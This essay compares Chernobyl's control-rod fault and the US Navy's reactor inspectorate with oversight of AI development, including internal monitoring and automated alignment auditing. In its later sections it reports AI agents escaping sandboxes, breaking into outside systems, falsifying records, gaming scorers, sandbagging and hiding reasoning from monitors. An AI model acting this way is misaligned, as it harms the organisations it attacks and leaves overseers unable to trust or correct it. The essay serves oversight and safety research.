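A government that brought AI development into a single secret project would depend on its own inspectors to find misalignment, because few outsiders could examine it. The Soviet nuclear power industry and the US Navy's reactor programme both ran dangerous machines with few outside critics. Soviet engineers found a serious fault in the Chernobyl reactor more than two years before it exploded in April 1986, and nobody fixed it. The Navy's internal inspectors have a much better record, but they have never had to work under a leader who was seizing power.

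### The fault in the reactor

Operators control a reactor with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. Lowering the rods slows the reaction, and raising them speeds it up. In an emergency, operators press a button that sends all the rods in.

Chernobyl used a Soviet reactor design called the RBMK, in which pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers explain why in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Most of the control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the button sent the rod back down, the graphite displaced this water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction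 there sped up.

The danger depended on how many rods were already in the core. The emergency button slowed the reaction strongly with the equivalent of 30 rods inserted, but sped it up for the first eight seconds with the equivalent of seven. The RBMK had a second weakness that could turn a brief surge into a disaster. Under some conditions, steam bubbles in the cooling water sped up the reaction, which produced more heat and steam.

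### Ten years of warnings

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, in Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one of the fuel channels. A Soviet state commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, later found this unconvincing. In 1976, experts assembled by a ministry had called for work on a faster emergency shutdown, which would have made little sense if the cause was a single faulty part. They apparently understood that the design was to blame, but nobody told the people who ran the other RBMKs.

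The authorities did make some changes, including richer fuel and a new control system. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they also told operators to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought this rule was for keeping the power even across the core. They did not know the main reason for it, and people break a rule more readily when they think it only helps the plant run smoothly.

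In late 1983, engineers starting up two new reactors found by experiment that the control rods could raise the power. One of the reactors was Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The designers may not have been surprised, since the chief design engineer had proposed a remedy for the effect in 1977. The project's scientific manager now warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that further analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations".

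The engineers who ran the tests proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how far operators could withdraw them. The chief design engineer told the other plants about the effect and said changes would follow, but none did. The limit he recommended was also too weak, because it would have let operators leave the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core. The IAEA describes a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

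Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 with the faulty rods and without a test of whether its turbine, while slowing down, could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. Staff attempting that test on 26 April 1986 created the conditions that nobody had expected by running the reactor at far lower power than planned and withdrawing almost all the rods. They probably didn't know how few rods remained in the core, because the computer that worked this out was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. When they put the rods back in, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

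The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably a decisive cause, but they don't claim to know what started the surge and suggest that slowing pumps may have contributed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejects this in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that the automatic controls coped with the slowing pumps. His account puts more of the blame on the designers, which is in his interest because others blamed him for the accident. But he and the advisers agree that the rods were dangerous, and insiders had known that since at least 1983.

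### Where the warning failed

The 1983 warning did not lead to action, though every earlier step worked. The tests produced a clear sign, engineers noticed it and broadly understood it, and the news reached the chief design engineer, who had the authority to act but didn't change the rods. Nobody made him change them. The regulator should have, but the IAEA's advisers found that it was not independent and could not resist the pressure to produce electricity. It had approved the RBMK even though the design broke many Soviet safety rules.

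In 1983, engineers proposed a limit on how far the control rods could be withdrawn. Cost and difficulty are a poor excuse for the delay in adopting one, because within a month and a half of the Chernobyl accident the authorities announced safety measures that included keeping the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

A second failure kept the warning from the operators, who had the most to lose and could have protected themselves without new equipment by leaving more rods in the core. The plants received notice of the effect in 1983, but the Soviet commission found that the designers never told staff how dangerous certain actions could be, and explained that the designers hadn't worked out the consequences themselves. Secrecy therefore wasn't the only obstacle. An office can receive a technical notice without anyone turning it into a warning for the person at the controls. Similarly,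 OpenAI's team saw agents leaving notes in May 2026, but its incident leaders didn't learn what this meant.

Outsiders could not have run the 1983 tests, but they might have forced somebody to act on the results. The IAEA's advisers believe that a proper independent review would "surely" have exposed the design's faults. Events after the accident give this some support. In August 1986 the Soviet government told foreign experts that the main cause was "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations (Los Angeles Times, 1986). It admitted that steam could speed up the reaction (Los Angeles Times, *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*), but it did not mention the rods.

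The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and didn't look for alternatives. Other analysts then tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data. Some couldn't make the figures match, so they looked for another cause and publicly suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. So within about a year, outsiders had worked out from incomplete data what insiders had kept quiet since 1983. But this happened only after a disaster had forced the Soviet government to release the data, and the official story had misled some of the outsiders at first.

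### How the US Navy checks its reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors on American warships from design to disposal (the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* calls this "total responsibility"). In 2003 it oversaw 103 reactors with a headquarters staff of 380, about half of them engineers.

President Reagan set out the naval reactor programme's present structure in an order of 1 February 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), which Congress later made law. The director normally serves for eight years, so a director who ignores a slow-growing fault is likely to still be in charge when it causes trouble. The U.S. Code (2023) gives the director power to write and enforce the programme's safety standards and a say in choosing the people who run its reactors. The U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* also gives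 the director direct access to the Secretary of Energy, which makes it harder for an official in between to block bad news.

The director places representatives at the laboratories and shipyards. They answer to headquarters rather than to the managers they watch, and they can stop work that looks unsafe. If a representative shuts down a training reactor, it can restart only after somebody explains the problem to the director and the director accepts the remedy. In practice, managers stop most unsafe work themselves, because they know how bad it looks if a representative has to step in.

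A shipyard first assesses its own work, the local representative checks that assessment, and a team from headquarters then reviews both and inspects the work directly. If the team finds a fault that the shipyard missed, it treats the poor self-assessment as a separate problem. Inspectors can arrive without notice, and representatives at shipyards sometimes watch a crew work for two hours. The headquarters engineers who wrote the technical requirements take part in the audits, so they can recognise faults that a general auditor might miss.

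A captain would also find it hard to hide a reactor problem, because more than one person at headquarters hears about it, as do the managers and the representative at the shipyard. Naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes so that rank doesn't stop a junior expert from contradicting a captain. Admiral Bowman, the director in 2003, was suspicious when staff told him that everyone agreed.

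The Chernobyl reactor went into service while engineers were still proposing fixes for its control rods. Under the US Navy's rules, a representative could have stopped it, and the designer would then have had to persuade someone who had no interest in selling electricity. The comparison is slightly unfair because the information about the Navy comes mainly from the programme's own officials describing how it should work, whereas investigators examined the Soviet system after it had failed.

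### How far the Navy's record can be trusted

The U.S. Navy reports that when the current director took over, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, credited the programme with more than 800 reactor-years of safe operation in eight years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. If serious accidents happened on average once every 270 reactor-years, the chance of having none in 800 would be only about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. But at one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance would be 45%, so we can't rule out that rate from these eight years alone. The programme's earlier decades provide more evidence.

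The RBMKs did far worse. The Soviet Union had 15 of them by April 1986, and the first had been in commercial operation for less than 12 years, so together they had run for well under 180 reactor-years. The IAEA lists three accidents in that time, in 1975, 1982 and 1986.

These figures don't show how much is due to good inspection and how much to good design, since the Navy's reactors have conservative designs with large safety margins. The Navy programme has also had more than half a century to learn about one kind of machine. AI developers replace their most advanced models within months, so an AI inspector would have much less time to learn what normal behaviour looks like. Navy programme officials have cautioned that its lessons may not transfer to organisations with other missions, cultures and leaders.

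A more serious doubt is about the people at the top. The Navy's leaders want to hear about reactor faults because they could lose a ship and its crew in a reactor accident. The programme's director answers to an elected president and Congress, and the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy to end the director's term early if both agree. The programme also publishes some information about itself, such as the Department of Energy's *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026).

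Without those conditions, the same structure could protect a corrupt director. The director writes the safety rules, enforces them, helps choose the staff and normally stays for eight years, so a corrupt one could fill the inspectorate with loyal people and would have few rivals inside the programme. The Navy's record is therefore good evidence that internal inspectors can detect faults in place of outsiders when their leader wants to know about them, but much weaker evidence about what they would do for a ruling group.

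### A proposal for a state AI project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. Several of her ideas resemble the Navy's, including parallel reports, technical inspectors and the power to stop work.

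Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. The reports would go to the project's leaders, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

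Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting employees of the AI project take a safety decision they disagree with to a panel. She bases this on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors. There, three people, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, review the case, and the employee can appeal. The AI project would also let somebody else argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. She wants the panel to resolve disagreements because leaders can easily ignore a complaint, roughly as the Soviet chief design engineer did with the proposals of 1983.

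Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run without first convincing a manager. They would ask a designated colleague to carry out the halt and justify it to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and ultimately from a board. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

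Congress would give the board legal authority. She suggests modelling appointments on existing nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. On one of them, no more than three of the five members can belong to the same party. Before the project trained a major new model, used it internally or gave it wider access, technical staff would have to convince a large majority of the board that the step was safe.

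This requirement addresses the failure at Chernobyl better than any of the reporting channels would. The RBMKs kept running unless somebody intervened, so a designer could keep them running by doing nothing. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, the model would be held back unless the board approved it. If approval required four votes on a five-member board, two honest members could block a dangerous model.

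### Proving a "substantial and specific danger"

An employee who couldn't get an answer from the panel or the board might want to tell someone else. The law that protects federal contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger would be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and nobody can say in advance exactly how it would happen.

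Suppose an engineer notices that a model's explanations don't match its actions. She thinks there is a 5% chance that it is hiding a goal, and a 10% chance that such a goal would lead to a disaster that kills a million people. That works out to an average of 5,000 deaths, which is surely a substantial danger. But she can't say what the model would do, when or to whom, so a court might not call the danger specific. Another expert could honestly put the chance of a hidden goal at 0.1%, which would reduce the average to 100 deaths. These numbers are invented, but real experts differ by similar amounts.

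The engineers who tested the RBMK's rods in 1983 had an easier case to make. They could measure the fault, describe the conditions that made it dangerous and repeat the experiment. Even so, colleagues who believed those conditions would never occur could have denied that the danger was substantial.

Hastings-Woodhouse would consider protecting anybody with a "reasonable belief" that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. The engineer in the example could probably meet that test. But it might also protect people who reveal dangerous secrets because they sincerely distrust the project. Congress could limit this problem by applying the test to reports made to inspectors and congressional committees, which can keep secrets, and a stricter one to public disclosures.

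Existing law may not protect employees who use an internal dissent panel. The federal office that handles such cases calls the question "untested", so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress write the protection into law.

### If the head of the project is seizing power

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the general problem of concentrated power outside her proposal's scope. But she asks the project to plan for a coup attempt by a group of insiders, and says that stopping them might take an emergency shutdown or military action. Which of her safeguards would still work depends on whether the project's director or the president is plotting the coup.

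| Safeguard | The director is the plotter | The president is the plotter |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent panel | Weak, because its members work for the project | Weak |
| Emergency message to the White House | Works | Reaches the plotter |
| Staff power to halt training | Works briefly, if the designated colleague cooperates | Works briefly, if the designated colleague cooperates |
| Board | Strong, if the director can't choose or dismiss its members | Weaker, because the president nominates them |
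| Special inspector general | Strong, because Congress receives the findings | Weaker, because the president can dismiss the inspector |

The last safeguard in the table is an official with the technical skill to audit the project. Inspectors general at US agencies can demand records and hear from whistleblowers. The Department of Defense inspector general's findings also go to Congress twice a year, and the public receives a version with national security secrets removed. A president could abuse this exception for secrets to hide signs of misalignment from the public, but some members of Congress would still have seen them.

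The safeguards that work best against a corrupt director are the ones the director doesn't control. The board and the inspector general are part of the state but don't answer to the director, so they count as outside channels in this case. To guard against a corrupt president, the project would need people whom the president couldn't appoint, dismiss or order to keep quiet. That mostly leaves Congress, the courts and employees willing to break the rules. The Senate could slow such a president down by confirming only honest experts, but not if the president's allies controlled it.

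Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the board to judge only whether a model is technically safe and to leave decisions about its use to others, partly to stop the board from becoming too powerful. A model that faithfully obeyed a president planning a coup might therefore pass. If the model also had a hidden goal of its own, the board would have good reason to reject it, and the president might then look for a more agreeable board.

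Centralising development could weaken the outside channels even if everyone involved meant well. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and thinks the project may have drafted many of the AI companies' staff. These people would make good inspectors, but the project's secrecy rules would bind them, leaving fewer experts free to criticise it.

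A company could build a similar inspectorate. Stix and colleagues recommend that each developer set up a board to oversee the internal use of its most advanced models and a team to enforce the board's rules. They also want developers to share safety information with government agencies. That would give a company's inspectors someone outside to turn to, but in a state project the agency and the developer could have the same boss.

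### A reactor does not hide its faults

The RBMK's control rods raised the power under certain conditions, whether or not anyone was watching. A test that finds no fault is therefore better evidence about a reactor than about an AI that may recognise the test and behave differently. An AI might also try to influence its inspectors, so Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the colleague who carries out emergency halts away from the model, in case it persuaded them not to act.

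The Navy has experience with people who hide faults. Its inspectors arrive unannounced and compare what a shipyard reports about itself with what they find. An AI inspectorate could likewise read records of a model's ordinary work without warning and check them against the model's account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their records, so this would help only if the model couldn't do the same.

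AI inspectors would also have to keep up with much faster research. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. She wants the project to set a firm limit on this acceleration, but a leader in a hurry to secure power would be tempted to lift it.

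## Monitoring by the AI companies themselves

AI companies already have something like the Navy's inspectorate, although AI models do most of the inspecting. In 2026 these monitors caught a lot of misbehaviour where companies had switched them on. The worst incidents happened where the monitors weren't running, and companies mostly checked for misbehaviour there only after an outsider had reported a problem.

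### What OpenAI's monitor covered

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the AI agents that write code for its staff. A second AI model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the record of each session, including the agent's chain of thought and everything it saw and did. The system sends the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

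The monitor caught agents disguising commands, using other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought the agents did this mostly because they were too eager to finish their tasks, and it had seen no sabotage or scheming. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-level alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level. At about seven alerts a day, people could look at every one.

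Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that only 0.001% to 0.01% of sessions reached human review. Such a low rate is reassuring only if the monitor rarely misses anything. As evidence that it does rarely miss things, OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't, so employees seem to have added nothing to detection in this kind of work. But this was an easy test, because employees report what looks odd to them, and an agent that hid its actions well could fool both them and the monitor. A misaligned model might also be lenient toward a copy of itself, so it helps that OpenAI has older models read the same sessions.

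The bigger problem was that the 99.9% referred only to coding work. The agents that left notes for one another in May and attacked Hugging Face in July were in training runs and tests, many of which the monitor didn't cover. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the old monitoring concentrated on internal use of the company's best models and on their main training runs. OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, says it concentrated on coding rather than research. Outside readers couldn't tell how much activity the March figures left out.

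### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's August post describes a much broader system. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI models, which review the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires it for any other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

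OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI's description, a person has to pause the work, although CyberScoop reported that work would pause automatically if a problem was unresolved. In late August, the company was still building a way to end tests when nobody answered the page.

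The most important change is to what staff must do when they are unsure. Under the new rule, the on-call staff who let the 27 June test continue would have had to show that the alarm was false.

A response within an hour would probably have prevented most of the damage, and would have been much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July. On 11 July the agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from one of its servers. But they needed several more hours to run their first command there, and almost another 13 to gain administrator access to several groups of its machines.

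### Whether existing safeguards would have caught the attack

OpenAI left the safeguards on its commercial products out of the July tests, but claims they would have flagged the attack. Its hacking filter would have marked the agents' work as dangerous. Such a flag would be weak evidence of misalignment, because the exercises were about hacking and the filter would probably have flagged an honest attempt too.

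OpenAI's other two experiments are more relevant. In one, using the tools and instructions from its commercial coding product could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. In the other, OpenAI ran an automatic reviewer over some records of the attack, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it ran them itself after studying the attack. They still suggest that its existing tools could have caught much of the misbehaviour, which supports internal monitoring but counts against how OpenAI used it. Research models often run without the safeguards applied to the models customers use, so a company's most capable models may have the fewest safeguards.

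### What made the companies look

The best case for internal monitoring is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It describes a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and that a few staff were using under supervision. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often looked for a way out. In one case it was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published them on GitHub.

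OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then restored limited access.

No outside event appears to have prompted any of this. OpenAI had restored access several weeks before it published the post, and Hugging Face had disclosed its break-in only four days before. Outsiders saw the results on GitHub but had no reason to see them as a warning. Others working on the same benchmark adopted the model's method, and several later records credit it.

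OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying cases where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model tried, for no good reason, to get into machines that belonged to other employees. It failed, but early warnings often look like minor oddities of this sort. In July, OpenAI had still not added comparable monitoring to its hacking tests, where it was running an unusually persistent research model.

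Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of the company's own test transcripts had found three breaches of real organisations. The post cites OpenAI's disclosure as background, so the disclosure very probably prompted the review. According to Anadolu Agency, the faulty tests dated back to April, which means Anthropic had held some of the evidence for months without recognising it.

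Anthropic then found a fourth case in a wider search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review. Few outsiders could search on this scale even if a company let them.

After the attack, OpenAI also searched millions of its training and test records. It found that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the attack. For example, one agent was told to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its computer and changed the time anyway, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI could have found such cases earlier, though it admits hindsight helped it know what to look for.

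| Warning | How the company found it | Outside prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding agents, March | Routine monitoring | None known |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, July | Supervised internal use | None known |
| Anthropic's three breaches, July | Review of old transcripts | Very probably OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's training records, August | Review of old records | The attack on Hugging Face |
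| Anthropic's fourth breach, September | Wider search of old transcripts | Indirectly, OpenAI's disclosure |

Companies can therefore detect a lot without help, but outsiders have strongly influenced where they look. OpenAI had the 19 July alert to lead it to its own role. Anthropic had no such alert, and without OpenAI's disclosure it might not have searched its transcripts until much later.

Pistillo and colleagues write that the serious incidents of 2026 involved all the leading AI companies. Yet Google and Meta supplied none of the published incidents in METR's catalogue. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports no incidents found none, didn't look for them, or didn't disclose them.

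### Why reading a model's reasoning works

A model has to keep track of many intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, and today's models do much of this in writing. A plan to cheat on a hard task therefore tends to appear in the text. Actions alone are more ambiguous. An agent that contacts a package store may be installing a program or looking for stolen answers, and its reasoning often shows which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. OpenAI also found that the models behind the July attack were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic scorer.

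Monitoring a model's reasoning works less well when the model doesn't realise it is doing anything wrong. In Anthropic's fourth case, according to SecurityWeek, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1%. A monitor looking for signs that the model knew it was doing wrong would have found very few, but one that checked who owned the systems could have caught the mistake.

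Researchers have warned that the method might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), led by Korbak and Balesni, called it promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that new training methods, different data or larger models could weaken the method. For example, if training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to keep misbehaving without writing about it. Easy tasks are already a problem because they need little written reasoning, as AISI's study of cheating showed.

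A model's design can also reduce how much of its reasoning it needs to write out. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model several times before producing the next token, so the model can do more of its thinking where nobody can read it. OpenAI denies that this design made Astra harder to monitor, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

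### GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that its models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when they knew somebody was monitoring it, and concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. By September the risk had grown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released, reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed.

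These findings come largely from tests where researchers asked the model to hide, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

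The number of flags is harder to interpret when a model is also harder to monitor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 90 of those cases, but it flagged Astra only 45 times. If the monitor still catches 90% of misbehavior, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it now catches only 45%, Astra misbehaved 100 times and hasn't improved. Astra's improvement is probably at least partly real, because monitors also see a model's actions, which are harder to hide than its intentions.

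Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September 2026, that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing" (quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*). Models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out. They also interact more with people, software and other AI systems, so one model's reasoning reveals less of what is going on. Pistillo and colleagues add that AI agents may soon choose a company's research directions, and that a misaligned agent could steer the company towards designs that are harder to monitor.

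This trend weakens detection by insiders more than detection by victims. A major reason to rely on internal monitors is that they can read a model's private reasoning, so they lose much of their advantage if that reasoning stops being informative. Victims never had access to it, and they can still see the damage on their own servers as well as before. OpenAI's new detectors, which examine a model's internal activity, may make up for some of the loss. OpenAI has concluded that it needs ways to audit its models beyond reading their reasoning.

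### Staff, leaders and a reason to publish

An alert helps only if someone knows it is their job to act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit its usual categories of safety and security incident. It is drafting rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may pause the work. These rules might have helped the team that saw the message board in May. But staff also need to feel safe disagreeing when a manager dismisses an alert, and OpenAI may have made that harder by firing three safety researchers in October.

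Leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have been willing to pause some work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Some of those environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring at the end of August.

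These decisions were sacrifices for companies competing with each other, but the companies made them after embarrassing incidents, when outsiders were watching. OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model is better evidence of what a company will do without outside pressure, though it was a much smaller sacrifice because few people were using the model.

Companies have some reasons to publish what they find. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that openness earns trust and encourages companies to compete on safety. OpenAI said it hoped its March account would help make such monitoring standard across the industry. But publishing details could help competitors, or teach a misaligned model how to avoid the monitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive details to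 regulators and trusted third parties.

Legal pressure on developers is weak. California requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers must disclose about internal use or what they must make public. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU code sends a report on how easily people can monitor a model to the AI Office. This would inform a regulator, but not necessarily the public.

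Officials can also press for answers after an incident. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details of the attack, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out. The subpoena probably didn't prompt the report, because OpenAI had promised one on 18 August. But by then the company was facing public questions it couldn't easily ignore.

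A company's internal bodies may not press for outside review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but hadn't.

### What a ruling group would keep

A ruling group would want to keep the monitoring software and might expand it, since an extra 20% on the computing bill is little to pay for catching a disloyal AI. But the group would decide what counts as an alert. It could have the monitors treat an agent that refused an illegal order as a serious threat, and ignore one that helped to hide the group's plans. The monitors also read what employees ask their agents to do, so they could be used to find staff who were starting to suspect the group.

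The group would also want technical staff to report disobedient AI, but only to people it trusted. Secrecy would make this difficult. Suppose an engineer finds an agent moving files to a server that she doesn't recognise. The agent may be misaligned, or it may be following an order that nobody has told her about. If she asks, she may reveal that she has seen something she shouldn't have, so she has good reason to say nothing. The group could then miss a real warning about its own AI.

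The group's willingness to stop would depend on how clear the danger was. It would shut down an AI that openly defied it. But a two-week pause over an ambiguous alert could ruin a plot that depended on speed, so the group would probably drop OpenAI's rule of pausing unless staff can rule out a problem. That rule matters most for early warnings, which are usually ambiguous.

The group would have almost no selfish reason to publish. Its silence would also make detection worse at other companies. OpenAI's disclosure in July, for example, very probably led Anthropic to search its own records. A group that controlled one company could still learn from its rivals' disclosures. If it controlled all the companies, there would be no rivals whose disclosures could prompt it to search its own records.

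## Automated auditors and AI models that report misconduct

A ruling group that could trust few people might have AI models inspect one another. Companies already run monitors that read records of a model's work. An AI auditor also questions the model, sets it tasks and sometimes examines its internal workings to find out what it is trying to do. Models could also report misconduct they come across in ordinary work. Both methods find real problems, but AI auditors sometimes excuse conduct they approve of, and models report misconduct inconsistently.

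### The search for a planted objective

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then challenged four teams to discover the objective without telling them what to look for. It was a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

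Researchers could use the game to measure auditing because they knew the right answer. But a team that has learned the answer can't play again, and expert auditors are scarce, so Anthropic built AI agents that could start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that an agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and to test them.

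The agents' success depended heavily on tools for examining the model's internal workings and a tool for searching its training data. An outside evaluator who can only exchange messages with a model has neither, and would probably do much worse at this game.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with each model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review. A commenter on the post complained that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous flaws, which were deliberately doing research badly and writing code that merely passes its tests.

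### What later tests found

A test on one model with one planted objective is weak evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. These ranged from flattery to a secret loyalty to Russia, whose interests the model subtly favoured in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

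The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the target. The best tool, which had another model write many different texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the target's internals were less effective, and none of the tools searched the target's training data. The average success rate was 22% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised for confessing.

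The scoring was generous. The agent made ten guesses each time and succeeded if any one was right, so it could do well while making nine false accusations. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model.

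The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested for false alarms in a game with human auditors (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed worse on some tests than they could. The other team spent 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers, but caught only one of the two and accused all three harmless models. The first team had deliberately given the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off the second team's lie detectors.

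The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer made every sandbagger show its full ability, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The error rates are very rough because the game used only five models and one team of auditors. But the game is especially relevant to a ruling group because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, it simulates a malicious developer training models to fool evaluators.

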